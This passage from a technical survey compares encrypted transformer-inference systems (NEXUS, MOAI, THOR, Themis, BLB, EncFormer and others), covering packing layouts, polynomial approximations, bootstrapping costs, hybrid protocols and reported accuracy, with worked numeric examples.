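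MOAI's saving depends on a large batch. A column of a 128-token prompt fills only 128 of a ciphertext's 32,768 slots, so MOAI puts 256 prompts side by side and divides the total time by 256. A single prompt would take as long as the full batch. All 256 prompts must come from one client, because ciphertexts under different keys cannot be combined. The reported average is 141 seconds per prompt on one Nvidia H200 processor, so the full batch takes about ten hours. MOAI computes the matrix products without rotations, but the server still performs one multiplication per weight, or 2.4 million for the matrix that widens each row from 768 numbers to 3,072.

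### Attention and the cost of changing layouts

The server also has to multiply encrypted matrices by each other. Take

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad K=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad QK^T = \begin{pmatrix}17&23\\39&53\end{pmatrix},$$

with one column per ciphertext. Multiplying matching columns slot by slot and adding gives $(1\cdot5+2\cdot6,\ 3\cdot7+4\cdot8) = (17,53)$, the main diagonal of $QK^T$. If the server first rotates the columns of $K$ by one place, it gets $(1\cdot7+2\cdot8,\ 3\cdot5+4\cdot6) = (23,39)$, the other diagonal. So columns go in and diagonals come out, and every diagonal after the main one costs a rotation of each column of $K$.

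Diagonals suit Softmax, which needs the sum of each row. The first slots of the two ciphertexts hold 17 and 23, both from the first row, so adding the ciphertexts gives (40, 92), the two row sums, without a rotation. Multiplying by the values then turns the diagonals back into columns. For a column (1, 2) of $V$, the server computes $(17,53)\cdot(1,2) + (23,39)\cdot(2,1) = (63,145)$, again slot by slot and with one rotated copy of the column. In MOAI, each step outputs the layout that the next step needs.

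In NEXUS, by contrast, $QK^T$ comes out in diagonals, while Softmax adds up numbers that lie next to each other in a row. To convert between the layouts, the server must rotate the data and pick out slots by multiplying with vectors of zeros and ones (masks), and each mask uses up a level. Zhang, Wang and colleagues object that NEXUS neither describes these conversions nor includes them in its timings, which are sums of separately measured steps. NEXUS does state that its end-to-end figure is roughly the sum of its small benchmarks.

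Batching creates a similar problem on a smaller scale. Suppose one ciphertext holds two vectors as [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6], and the server must shift each vector left by one place to get [2, 3, 1, 5, 6, 4]. Rotating the whole ciphertext by one place would move the 4 into the first vector, so the server needs two rotations and two masks. If the server interleaves the vectors as [1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6], one rotation by two places gives the correct interleaved result, [2, 5, 3, 6, 1, 4]. MOAI interleaves vectors this way throughout.

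Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted the key switches in one layer of BERT-base for their own system and three others. THOR (2024) was the first to run encrypted BERT-base end to end, and it lays out matrices by diagonals. Powerformer (2024) replaces Softmax and normalization with simpler functions.

| Product | NEXUS | THOR | Powerformer | MOAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From $X$ to $Q$, $K$ and $V$ | 768 | 192 | 122 | 0 |
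| $QK^T$ | 780 | 460 | 486 | 390 |
| Softmax result times $V$ | – | 492 | 457 | 444 |
| Project back | 9,216 | 122 | 75 | 0 |
| First feed-forward matrix | 1,536 | 448 | 135 | 0 |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 6,144 | 160 | 132 | 0 |
| Total | over 18,444 | 1,874 | 1,407 | 834 |

The dash marks a step that NEXUS does not specify. MOAI is only slightly ahead of THOR and Powerformer in the two attention products, so its lead comes almost entirely from the products with weights. MOAI's counts also assume a full batch, whereas THOR fills its slots with diagonals from the attention heads of the same prompt. THOR's layout is much better for a hospital with one clinical note to summarize.

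### Wide models and the work of encoding weights

THOR multiplies by the weights with a classic method that also uses diagonals. The server multiplies each diagonal of the weight matrix by a copy of the encrypted vector, rotated to match, and adds the results. THOR shifts some of the rotations from the encrypted data to the weights, which the server can rearrange with very little computation because they are not encrypted. But before multiplying a ciphertext by a vector of plain weights, the server must encode the vector as a polynomial of the same size as the ciphertext.

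Fan and colleagues found that this step dominates in a bigger model. They adapted THOR's layout to Llama 3 8B, which has rows of 4,096 numbers where BERT-base has 768, and profiled one layer. Arranging and encoding weights took 28.0 of the 44.1 seconds spent on linear operations. In the adapted layout, each encoded diagonal worked with only one input ciphertext and one rotation, so the server had to encode the same weights repeatedly, producing 425,984 encoded pieces per layer. Storing all the pieces in advance would avoid this repeated encoding but take a great deal of memory.

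Their own system, Themis, orders the data by feature (by column of $X$) between layers and builds temporary layouts inside the projections and the attention step. One encoded diagonal can then be reused for many input ciphertexts, which cuts the number of encodings to between an eighth and a sixteenth of what diagonal packing without reuse needs. In one layer, the products with weights take 5.3 seconds, compared with 41.4 in the THOR version. The two attention products together take 0.8 seconds instead of 12.3, because $QK^T$ comes out in the layout that Softmax uses, and Softmax's output is in the layout that the product with $V$ uses. Themis spends slightly longer on conversions (1.27 seconds against 0.92), but the whole layer takes 11 seconds instead of 61. The THOR version is Fan and colleagues' own adaptation of a system built for BERT, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast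 THOR's designers could make it on Llama.

Themis and THOR pack numbers into slots. Other protocols encode the numbers directly as polynomial coefficients, which turns multiplication by the weights into a few ordinary matrix multiplications on unencrypted numbers. The nonlinear functions still need slots, so the server has to convert between the two forms in every layer, which uses up levels.

### Euston and STIP

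Two preprints from early 2026 propose ways to shrink the matrices and reduce the number of ciphertexts. One of them, *Euston* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), uses the singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into simpler ones so that a low-rank matrix takes up much less space. Combined with a new batching method, this made matrix multiplication 90 times as fast as in NEXUS. *Euston* also reports a 165.7-fold speedup for the nonlinear functions, where it uses column and diagonal packing to avoid rotations. *Breaking Euston* (2026) presents an attack that recovers private data from Euston, and concludes that encrypting only a low-rank representation of the data is often not enough. Euston's speed is therefore a poor benchmark for systems that encrypt everything.

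*STIP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a CKKS slot can hold a complex number, and so two real ones. It computes two outputs at once in the real and imaginary parts, which halves the rotations in products of two ciphertexts. It pairs neighbouring attention heads the same way in the projections, and packs several columns into each ciphertext to fill the unused slots. With 256 prompts at a time, Wang and colleagues measured STIP as 2.3 times as fast as MOAI and 4.8 times as fast as THOR. Packing accounts for only part of this speedup, because STIP also replaces Softmax with a Gaussian kernel, a score that falls off with the distance between query and key and needs neither a maximum nor a division.

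*Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (2023) has the same abbreviation as the 2026 system, but it relies on three parties and protects the data by permuting it instead of using encrypted packings.

### NEXUS's preprocessing and the word "non-interactive"

NEXUS has a second way to multiply by the weights, which does most of the computation before the prompt exists. We can illustrate it with the numbers from the Nimbus example, using arithmetic modulo 100.

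1. The server encrypts the weight rows (2, 5) and (1, 3) under its own key and sends them to the client.
2. The client picks a random row $U$, say (62, 15), and computes the encrypted product $UW = (139, 355)$, or (39, 55).
3. The client encrypts this result again, under its own key, and returns it. The server removes its own layer of encryption and now holds (39, 55) under the client's key alone.
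4. Later, the client has a prompt with the row $X = (3, 1)$. It sends $X - U$, which is (41, 86), without encryption, because the random $U$ hides the prompt.
5. The server multiplies (41, 86) by $W$, which gives (68, 63), and adds the stored ciphertext. The result is an encryption of (107, 118), or (7, 18), the correct row of $XW$.

Two layers of encryption can come off in either order because each layer only adds a term to the second part of the ciphertext. A ciphertext under the server's key is a pair $(a,\ as_S + m)$, leaving out the noise. The client adds $as_C$ to the second part, and the server can then subtract $as_S$ to get $(a,\ as_C + m)$, a valid ciphertext under the client's key. During the request itself, the server multiplies only unencrypted numbers, which takes little computation. For a 256 × 768 by 768 × 64 product, Zhang and colleagues put the traffic at 5 ciphertexts,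 compared with 52 for BOLT and BumbleBee, if the client spreads the traffic for the encrypted weights over 256 inputs.

They argue that the protocol remains non-interactive because, once the client has a prompt, it still sends one message and receives one reply. This is true of the online phase, but only step 1 is a one-time setup. The random $U$ works like a one-time pad, so for every batch of inputs the client must choose a new $U$, multiply it by the encrypted weights and upload the result. This makes the preparation more like the Beaver triples of an interactive protocol than like evaluation keys. It also requires substantial work from the client, and Gao and colleagues say that Euston reduces the client's preprocessing overhead by a factor of up to 3,100 compared with NEXUS.

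The client must also know $X$ to send $X - U$. It knows the input to the first block, but in later blocks $X$ is an intermediate result that exists only as a ciphertext on the server. The client would have to decrypt it before masking it, which would take another exchange. MOAI, THOR and Themis have no such stage and fully fit the definition.

### Replacing comparisons with polynomials

NEXUS compares numbers using polynomials that approximate the sign of a number. For example, applying the simple polynomial $(3x - x^3)/2$ repeatedly to 0.5 gives 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. Positive numbers move towards 1 in this way and negative ones towards −1, but numbers close to zero move slowly, and 0.01 reaches only 0.05 after four steps. NEXUS chains four polynomials of degree 9 in the same way. Because of the slow movement near zero, its sign function is reliable only for inputs at least about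 a millionth of the range away from zero.

NEXUS uses three such comparisons to compute GELU in pieces, much as BumbleBee does. The pieces are zero below −4, a cubic from −4 to −1.95, a degree-6 polynomial from −1.95 to 3, and $x$ above 3. The server multiplies each piece by a selector that should be 1 for the right piece and 0 for the others, then adds the products.

This works as long as the inputs stay between −8 and 8, and Zhang and colleagues report that all their inputs did. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues observed GELU inputs from −20 to 10 in BERT-base. NEXUS divides its inputs by 8 to bring them between −1 and 1, so −20 would become −2.5. Repeatedly applying the simple polynomial above would turn −2.5 into 4.1, then −27, then about 10,000, making the selectors meaningless.

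Scaling for a wider range does not fully solve this, because an encrypted selector is never exactly zero. BumbleBee's degree-6 polynomial, the model for NEXUS's own, is about 109,000 at −20. If its selector is 0.00001 instead of 0, the polynomial adds about 1.1 to a result that should be 0. Interactive protocols can use the same pieces safely because their selectors are exact bits.

MOAI therefore avoids selectors. It rewrites GELU in terms of the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a smooth step from −1 to 1, and approximates tanh with a single degree-23 polynomial on the interval from −20 to 10. Themis also uses one polynomial per function and interval.

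With a single polynomial, however, a wide interval is expensive. To fit a function between $-h$ and $h$, one can first shrink the interval to the range from −1 to 1, which makes every bend in the function $h$ times as sharp, and a polynomial needs a high degree to follow sharp bends. Fan and colleagues give a standard bound, by which a degree of

$$d \ge h\left(\frac{C}{\tau}\right)^{1/s}$$

is enough, where $\tau$ is the largest error allowed and $C$ and $s$ describe how smooth the function is. Doubling the interval doubles this degree. It raises the number of levels only by about one, since a server can evaluate a polynomial of degree $d$ in roughly $\log_2 d$ levels, but the number of multiplications grows as well.

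When a function is flat at both ends, MOAI can extend the approximation interval with less computation by first applying a cubic that shrinks large inputs. For example, a polynomial may approximate the hyperbolic tangent only between −10 and 10. The cubic $x - 4x^3/2700$ maps 15 to 10 but leaves 1 almost unchanged, at 0.9985. The hyperbolic tangent is almost 1 at both 10 and 15, so applying the cubic first hardly changes the result and extends the approximation to inputs between −15 and 15.

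### Division and Softmax

For the division in Softmax, NEXUS and MOAI use Goldschmidt's method. To find $1/s$ for an $s$ between 0 and 2, write $s = 1 - e$ and multiply

$$\frac{1}{s} = (1+e)(1+e^2)(1+e^4)(1+e^8)\cdots,$$

where each power of $e$ is the square of the one before. For $s = 0.5$, four factors give 1.99997, almost exactly 2. For $s = 0.01$, four factors give 14.9, when the answer should be 100, and it takes ten factors to reach 99.997. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern, with errors that grow quickly near zero, and concluded that Softmax needs at least ten iterations.

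The exponentials in a row can have a small sum because NEXUS subtracts the same constant from every row of scores. The interactive protocols subtract each row's largest score instead, so the exponentials add up to at least 1, but finding that score under encryption would take several sign functions. The constant does not affect the final result of Softmax, but if a row's largest score is 5 below the constant, that row's largest exponential is only 0.007.

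NEXUS approximates the exponential as $(1 + x/256)^{256}$, using eight squarings. At $x=-1$ this gives 0.3672, compared with the true value of 0.3679. MOAI uses the same formula, and its whole Softmax needs 20 levels: 8 for the exponential, 11 for the division and 1 for the last product.

Themis squares something else. Its Softmax follows an algorithm by Cho and colleagues that rests on the identity

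$$\mathrm{Softmax}(2x)_i = \frac{\mathrm{Softmax}(x)_i^2}{\sum_j \mathrm{Softmax}(x)_j^2}.$$

Squaring the entries of a Softmax and dividing by their sum gives the Softmax of the doubled scores. For example, squaring (1/3, 2/3) gives (1/9, 4/9), and dividing by the sum, 5/9, gives (0.2, 0.8). Themis subtracts a constant from the scores and divides them by $2^k$, so that they lie between $-\ln n$ and 0 for a row of $n$ scores. On this short interval, a low-degree polynomial approximates the exponential well enough. Themis then applies the doubling step $k$ times to get the Softmax of the original scores. For 128 scores, $\ln n$ is 4.85, so scores spread over a range of 15 need two doublings. Most layers of Llama 3 8B need two, the first two layers need four, and the last needs five.

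Each doubling requires the inverse square root of a row's sum, which is difficult to compute but is needed for only one number per row. Themis keeps these sums in a few separate ciphertexts and bootstraps only those, while the full table of scores goes through multiplications and squarings.

Normalization also needs an inverse square root, and MOAI reports another range problem in NEXUS at this step. Like East, NEXUS multiplies through by the row length to avoid a division. With 768 numbers per row, the sum of squares then grows to the order of $768^3$, about 450 million, far outside the interval where NEXUS's Newton iteration works. MOAI scales the sum down by a known constant before taking the root.

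### Keeping Llama's numbers inside the interval

Large language models make the range problem worse, because a few of their internal numbers are much larger than the rest. The server applies the same polynomial to every slot of a ciphertext, so one outlier makes it use a wide interval, and hence a high degree, for all of them. Fan and colleagues adopt two remedies from earlier work on encrypted Llama.

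Some outliers come from attention sinks, tokens at the start of the text that collect a large share of the attention. A protocol can handle these by putting a fixed, public prefix in front of every prompt. The prefix is the same for every user, so the server can compute its keys and values once, without encryption, and reuse them. The largest numbers then occur in the prefix, where the server doesn't need a polynomial.

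Other outliers appear in particular columns of $X$ in many layers. To shrink them, the server multiplies the data by an orthogonal matrix $H$, which can change a vector's direction but not its length. A suitable $H$ spreads a single large entry evenly over its row, so an outlier of 1,000 in a row of 4,096 numbers becomes entries of about 16. Multiplying the weights by $H^T$ keeps the result the same, because $XW = (XH)(H^TW)$. The server can merge $H^T$ with the weights in advance, so this method adds no encrypted operations.

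To set the endpoints of each interval, Fan and colleagues ran the model on sample texts, recorded the smallest and largest inputs to each function in every layer, and widened the resulting intervals by a factor of 1.2. The ranges were very similar for two different collections of text, although a few positions in the model deviated. They acknowledge that this method does not guarantee that every prompt stays within the intervals.

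A polynomial usually grows fast outside the interval it was fitted to, so an input outside that interval can produce a large error, which the normalization and attention steps then spread to other values. The server cannot detect this because it sees only ciphertexts, and the client decrypts a reply that may be nonsense or plausible but wrong. Fitting the polynomial over a wider interval makes such failures rarer, but by the bound above, each extra 20% of width adds about 20% to the degree.

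Accepting larger errors inside the interval saves levels with less overhead. Fan and colleagues added random errors to the functions in an unencrypted model and checked how much its predictions worsened. The model tolerated errors of up to 0.02 in SiLU, about 80 times the usual target of $2^{-12}$. Allowing these larger errors cut the combined degree of the SiLU polynomials in all 32 layers from 2,048 to 736.

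### Exact table lookup with TFHE

Another homomorphic scheme, TFHE, doesn't need approximations fitted to an interval. It encrypts small whole numbers and can apply any function to them during bootstrapping. The server writes the function's values into the coefficients of a polynomial and shifts the polynomial by the encrypted number, which moves the right value to the front. For example, if the values are the squares 0, 1, 4 and 9 and the encrypted number is 2, shifting by two places moves the 4 to the front. The server then extracts it without learning which entry it was.

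The standard method handles only a few bits, and transformers need more. *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports GPT-2's perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. Perplexity was 24.4 with 20-bit nonlinear functions. It rose to 16,275 with 4-bit numbers in normalization alone, but only to 26.3 with 4-bit numbers in the linear layers alone.

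TIGER keeps the linear layers in CKKS and computes the nonlinear ones in TFHE. Advanced lookup methods handle inputs of up to about 20 bits, and TIGER handles longer inputs by splitting them. To compute $e^{-x}$ for any 32-bit $x$, it looks up the middle 20 bits in a table. The lowest six bits represent a tiny number $r$, so it approximates $e^{-r}$ as $1 - r$. If any of the top six bits is set, $x$ is at least 64 and $e^{-x}$ is effectively zero.

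This approach is slow. Chen and colleagues estimate that one GPT-2 block takes 986 seconds on a single Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada, 971 of them for the nonlinear functions. In Themis, evaluating the nonlinear polynomials in a layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B takes less than half a second on an H100. Better hardware cannot explain a gap that large, so for now designers have good reason to put up with intervals.

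### Where the levels go

NEXUS uses parameters that allow 35 successive multiplications, or levels. Bootstrapping uses 14 of them, which leaves 21 for the transformer. The table tracks the levels through one layer of BERT-base, but its times are CPU seconds per input for all 12 layers combined, averaged over a batch of 32.

| Step | Levels left, before → after | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Form $Q$, $K$, $V$ | 21 → 20 | 65 |
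| $QK^T$ | 20 → 19 | 14 |
| Softmax | 19 → 3 | 47 |
| Softmax result times $V$ | 3 → 2 | 9 |
| Project back | 2 → 1 | 2 |
| **Bootstrap** | 1 → 17 | 127 |
| Normalize | 17 → 1 | 16 |
| **Bootstrap** | 1 → 17 | 127 |
| First feed-forward matrix | 17 → 16 | 48 |
| GELU | 16 → 2 | 44 |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 2 → 1 | 8 |
| **Bootstrap** | 1 → 17 | 127 |
| Normalize | 17 → 1 | 16 |
| **Bootstrap** | 1 → 21 | 153 |

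(The paper gives the level after $QK^T$ as 21, evidently a misprint for 19.) Choosing the output label takes another 54 seconds, for a total of 857 seconds. The four bootstraps take 534 seconds of that total, or 62.3%.

NEXUS places its bootstraps according to the width of the data. The input and output of GELU are 128 × 3,072 matrices, each of which fills 12 ciphertexts. Multiplying by the second feed-forward matrix reduces the data to 128 × 768, which fits into three. Bootstrapping time is proportional to the number of ciphertexts, so a bootstrap right after GELU would take four times as long as one after that multiplication. NEXUS therefore enters the feed-forward network with exactly enough levels to get through it. Where 17 levels are enough, it restores only 17, which is faster than restoring all 21.

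MOAI extends this idea to the middle of Softmax. Once the server has added up the exponentials, the sums fit into a single ciphertext, while the scores take many. MOAI bootstraps the sums just before the lengthy division, so the scores need only 10 levels for Softmax instead of 20. The matrix products before Softmax can then start from a lower level, where ciphertexts are smaller and every operation is faster.

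With fewer rotations, bootstrapping takes up an even larger share of the running time. On an Nvidia A100, it takes 228 of MOAI's 284 seconds per input, compared with 338 of THOR's 602. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied their packing to Powerformer's simplified functions, bootstrapping time fell to 103 seconds. Softmax and normalization had together taken less than three seconds, so replacing them saves time mainly because the replacements use fewer levels. However, Powerformer requires retraining the model to imitate the original.

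In wider models, linear operations take a larger share of the time, because doubling the width of $X$ doubles the number of ciphertexts to bootstrap but quadruples the number of weights to multiply by. In Themis, a typical Llama layer takes 11.1 seconds, of which linear operations take 5.7 and bootstrapping takes 2.3.

### Accuracy compared with the unencrypted model

The published accuracy losses are small. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first without and then with encryption. The SST-2 task is to judge whether a film review is positive.

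| System and model | RTE | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS, BERT-base | 70.04 → 69.88 | 92.36 → 92.11 | 90.30 → 89.90 |
| NEXUS, Llama 3 8B | 82.75 → 81.24 | 94.94 → 94.46 | 90.70 → 90.20 |
| MOAI, BERT-base | 65.7 → 65.5 | 93.9 → 93.8 | 90.7 → 90.5 |
| MOAI, Llama 3 8B | 84.2 → 82.2 | 94.9 → 94.5 | 94.2 → 93.6 |

NEXUS's figures call for some caution. On the usual 277 RTE examples, 194 correct answers give 70.04% and 193 give 69.68%, so the reported 69.88% is either an average or an error. If NEXUS's layouts really do not connect, as MOAI argues, it is also unclear what kind of run produced these scores. The two papers disagree about whether GELU's inputs stay within NEXUS's interval, perhaps because they used differently fine-tuned copies of BERT-base.

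Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted how often MOAI's encrypted BERT-base gave a different answer from the unencrypted model, which is more informative than the change in score. The answers differed on 42 of 3,001 RTE examples, 27 of 5,464 QNLI examples and 4 of 1,822 SST-2 examples. On RTE, 1.4% of the answers changed but the score fell by only 0.2 points, because some wrong answers became right. They also found that the error grew over the first six or seven of the 12 layers and then levelled off.

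There is less evidence for Themis. Fan and colleagues found that, without encryption, replacing the nonlinear functions with their polynomials raised perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79 on 1,016 tokens of text. For the encrypted model, they report only that all three runs of one test with a 128-token prompt produced the expected next token.

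## Designs between the two: hybrids, client refreshing and several servers

Bootstrapping takes most of the running time in non-interactive systems, while two-party interactive systems spend much of theirs waiting for messages. Several designs avoid bootstrapping by adding some interaction. Hybrids keep the wide matrix products under CKKS and switch to a two-party protocol for the nonlinear functions. In client refreshing, the client decrypts intermediate values, computes the nonlinear functions and sends back fresh ciphertexts. Multi-server designs need little or no homomorphic encryption, because the client splits its prompt among servers that it assumes will not collude.

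### From CKKS to shares and back

BOLT and BumbleBee go back to shares after almost every product, while BLB, the system from *Breaking the Layer Barrier*, stays under encryption longer. The paper reports that truncations and conversions made up over 80% of BumbleBee's traffic. The approximations of the nonlinear functions consist largely of additions and multiplications, which CKKS can do. BLB therefore computes the end of a normalization, the matrix product after it and the first steps of GELU as one encrypted chain, and a block has five such chains. CKKS rescaling replaces truncation, and the parties need shares only for comparisons, selections, reciprocals and inverse square roots.

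At the end of a chain, the server holds a CKKS ciphertext, which the parties turn into shares as follows.

1. The server picks a random polynomial $R$, adds it to the ciphertext and sends the result to the client.
2. The client decrypts and keeps what it sees, the encoded data plus $R$. The server keeps $-R$. These are shares modulo the CKKS modulus.
3. The parties convert them to shares modulo a power of two, which suits the comparison protocols. The shares may wrap around the old modulus, so this takes a comparison, as truncation does.
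4. Each party decodes its own share from polynomial coefficients into slots. Neither needs the other for this, because decoding a sum gives the sum of the decoded parts.

To return from secret shares to CKKS ciphertexts, each party encodes its share as a polynomial, and together they convert the shares to the CKKS modulus. The client encrypts its share and sends it, and the server adds its own share to the ciphertext. The resulting ciphertext is fresh, so it has all its levels and the server never has to bootstrap.

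A poorly chosen mask $R$ can leak information about the weights. MP2ML, a 2020 system whose conversion later systems reused, drew a uniformly random number for every slot and then encoded these numbers as a polynomial. Encoding makes each coefficient a weighted average of thousands of slot values, and such averages are mostly close to zero. With 8,192 coefficients, nearly all of the mask's coefficients are within about 1% of the modulus from zero. If the modulus were a million, a true coefficient of 300,000 would almost always reach the client as a number between 290,000 and 310,000. The client would then know the coefficient's approximate value and, because the coefficient depends on the weights, learn something about them. BLB draws the coefficients of $R$ uniformly instead, so the client sees a uniformly random polynomial whatever the weights are.

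Decoding also multiplies by fractions, which would normally require more truncations and more messages. BLB avoids the extra messages by doing this step with 40 extra bits. Each party can then truncate its own share alone, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of a serious error.

*EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cuts the traffic of the conversion itself. Like STIP (2026), it uses complex slots to send two real vectors in one ciphertext. The server also drops the levels a ciphertext no longer needs before sending it, because the ciphertext is about to leave encryption. For two vectors, there and back, traffic fell from 21 megabytes to 10.5 with complex slots, and to 6.4 with both changes. On a slow connection (100 megabits per second, 80-millisecond round trip), the time fell from 2.0 seconds to 0.6.

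Converting more ciphertexts to shares than necessary can sometimes be better. For GELU, the parties could convert only the input, which fits into 12 ciphertexts per block, and evaluate the polynomials on shares. EncFormer's server instead evaluates both polynomials under encryption and converts the results along with the input. This takes 36 ciphertexts but leaves only comparisons and selections to the interactive part. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this helps on their wide-area networks and makes little difference on a local one. With a slower CKKS library, the extra encrypted work can outweigh the benefit.

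### What the hybrids save

The table shows GPU times for BERT-base with 128 tokens. The fast network carries one gigabit per second with a 0.3-millisecond round trip, and the slow one is the connection described above.

| System | Minutes, fast network | Minutes, slow network | Reported traffic (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 15.5 | 122.7 | 63.6 |
| BumbleBee | 4.3 | 21.3 | 5.8 |
| BLB | 2.5 | 13.2 | 3.0 |
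| EncFormer | 2.1 | 8.9 | 2.2 |

BLB cuts traffic 21-fold compared with BOLT, partly by using a newer kind of oblivious transfer, which BumbleBee also uses. When BLB and BOLT use the same kind, the reduction is about fourfold. The longer chains require more computation from the server. Without a GPU, BLB took 6.1 minutes on the fast network and BumbleBee took 5.0, so BLB's design best suits a provider with GPUs or a client on a slow connection.

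EncFormer's traffic figure is probably too low because it leaves out the conversions. Zhu and colleagues say these would add about 10%, but their own size formula implies more. It counts 16 bytes for each coefficient and each prime factor left in the ciphertext's modulus, so a ciphertext with 32,768 coefficients takes up a megabyte even when only two factors are left. EncFormer converts 72 ciphertexts per block, which over 12 blocks would add at least 0.9 gigabytes. Its total would then be about the same as BLB's, which includes conversions.

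Zhu and colleagues also rebuilt EncFormer on the library they used for THOR and Powerformer. EncFormer ran BERT-base in 180 seconds on the fast network and 218 on the slow one, compared with 623 for THOR and 344 for Powerformer. They describe these as times per layer, but THOR's bootstrapping time matches the figure MOAI reports for the whole model. Bootstrapping accounts for 338 seconds of THOR's time and 104 of Powerformer's. The hybrid is therefore faster even on the slow network, as long as the client stays connected throughout.

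EncFormer also saves rounds by simplifying the functions, as Powerformer does. It replaces Softmax with $(x+c)^5/R$, where $c$ and $R$ are public constants, so the parties don't need an exponential, a maximum or a division. Normalization uses a fixed scale instead of the inverse square root, so the parties can compute it on their shares without exchanging messages. Zhu and colleagues count seven rounds per block, three for Softmax and four for GELU. This count treats a multiplication and its truncation as one round and leaves out the conversions, so the parties exchange more messages than it suggests.

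The simplified functions require training for each task. EncFormer scored 70.0% on RTE and 91.8% on SST-2, compared with 72.6% and 92.4% for the ordinary model. BLB keeps BumbleBee's Softmax and normalization and BOLT's GELU, and runs existing models without retraining. Across three models and four tests, its accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the unencrypted model's. BLB gives accuracy as a reason for not using a fully homomorphic design, and reports errors of up to 297% in the approximated functions when running NEXUS's published code.

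### An earlier attempt with garbled circuits

Wang and Kuang (2024), in *CipherFormer*, tried to save rounds by computing the nonlinear functions in constant-round garbled circuits. For products of two encrypted matrices, CipherFormer's server sends masked factors to the client, which does part of the multiplication in the clear. To multiply 7 by 8 modulo 100 with the random masks 30 and 50, the server subtracts the masks under encryption, and the client decrypts 77 and 58. The client multiplies these to get 66 and returns encryptions of 77, 58 and 66. The server then computes

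$$66 + 77\cdot50 + 30\cdot58 + 30\cdot50 = 7156,$$

which is 56 modulo 100, still encrypted. The masks hide the factors from the client, and the whole product takes two one-way messages. The client also repacks the factors before encrypting them again, which saves the server much of the work of multiplying encrypted matrices.

Softmax is harder because exponentials and divisions require large circuits. Wang and Kuang replace the exponentials with ReLU and, in a faster version, drop the division too. This cuts the number of gates that require traffic from 56,300 to 16,200 for a row of 100 scores. Without the division, the server can also multiply $K^T$ by $V$ before involving $Q$, which is faster for long texts and narrow models. On Yelp reviews, the fastest version took 5.2 seconds and 32 megabytes, after 14 seconds and 43 megabytes of preparation. Accuracy did not drop on Yelp, but it fell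 from 83.5% to 78.5% on IMDB film reviews.

The tests used models with only one or two blocks and rows of 32 or 64 numbers, and the client and server were two threads on one machine. Wang and Kuang leave larger models to future work. (*EncFormer* lists CipherFormer among the purely homomorphic systems, but its parties exchange messages throughout.)

### Letting the client compute the nonlinear functions

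A client that can decrypt intermediate values can also apply the nonlinear functions to them directly. It computes an exact Softmax on the plaintext, so the server needs no polynomial approximations, input intervals or comparison protocol. The client then encrypts the results afresh, which replaces bootstrapping, as in the hybrids.

Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, tested this design on DNAGPT, a transformer for DNA sequences with 100 million parameters. In their scenario, the client is a data owner who has an ordinary processor but no GPU and wants to use a model offered only as a service. Like BERT-base, DNAGPT has 12 blocks and rows of 768 numbers. The test input had 103 tokens. In each block, the work passes between the client and the server as follows.

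1. For normalization, the server computes each row's variance under encryption, and the client returns its inverse square root.
2. The server multiplies by the weights and computes the attention scores. The client decrypts 91 ciphertexts of scores, applies Softmax to complete rows, and encrypts the result in 727 ciphertexts.
3. The server computes the attention output, and the two normalize again as in step 1.
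4. The server multiplies by the first feed-forward matrix, the client applies GELU, and the server finishes the block.

Between blocks, the client also decrypts and re-encrypts the whole hidden state. The ciphertexts need only enough levels for the longest computation between two exchanges with the client, however many blocks the model has. In this design, 13 levels were enough.

Galanopoulos and colleagues also built a non-interactive version with polynomials, which completed one block. When configured to run several blocks in a row, it ran out of memory before doing any useful arithmetic, because the encryption context and evaluation keys alone needed more than the GPU's 80 gigabytes. Polynomials and bootstrapping require a larger modulus, which makes the keys larger. The version with client refreshing peaked at 9.6 gigabytes. THOR does run 12 blocks non-interactively, so Galanopoulos and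 colleagues attribute the memory limit to their own library, parameters, packing and hardware.

The complete run took 6,683 seconds, or 1.86 hours, on one GPU. It produced the same label as the unencrypted model, and the final score differed by about one part in a hundred million. The test used only one input, so it does not measure accuracy over a test set, though errors this small would rarely change a label. The client's work took 956 seconds, about a seventh of the encrypted computation. That share should shrink in wider models, because the client's work grows linearly with width while the server's matrix products grow with its square.

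In this implementation, client refreshing saved memory but not time. On similar hardware, THOR takes about ten minutes for a 128-token BERT-base prompt, with no help from the client. Avoiding bootstrapping therefore does not guarantee speed, though refreshing may not be inherently slow, since the two systems use different software.

Traffic may be the bigger obstacle. The client and server were parts of one program, so the 857 client operations in each block were function calls, not network messages. By the size formula in *EncFormer*, a fresh ciphertext with these parameters is about 15 megabytes. If the client sent all 727 Softmax ciphertexts at full size, it would upload almost 11 gigabytes per block and about 130 gigabytes for the whole model, which takes half an hour at 70 megabytes per second. Independent ciphertexts can be sent together, so the model would need only about 60 rounds,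 with four exchanges per block and one refresh between blocks.

The client also sees the full intermediate values, whereas in a hybrid it sees only masked ones. A determined client could therefore recover the weights piece by piece, so Galanopoulos and colleagues do not claim to keep the weights secret. They mention Safhire, a similar design for image models, which shuffles the values before the client sees them to make this recovery harder.

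### Three servers with overlapping shares

Both hybrids and client refreshing need a client that stays online and does substantial work. A client can avoid this by splitting its prompt into shares for several servers, which then compute on the shares without its help.

*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses three computing servers. All its protocols are for three parties, although later papers sometimes list it as a two-party system. The client and the model owner each split their data among the servers and can then leave the computation. The servers send the client shares of the result.

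PUMA splits each secret into three pieces and gives each of its three servers two of them. To share 7 modulo 100, the client might choose 62, 31 and 14, which add up to 107, or 7 modulo 100. Server A gets 62 and 31, server B gets 31 and 14, and server C gets 14 and 62. Each server lacks one piece, so it learns nothing about the secret, but any two servers together have all three pieces.

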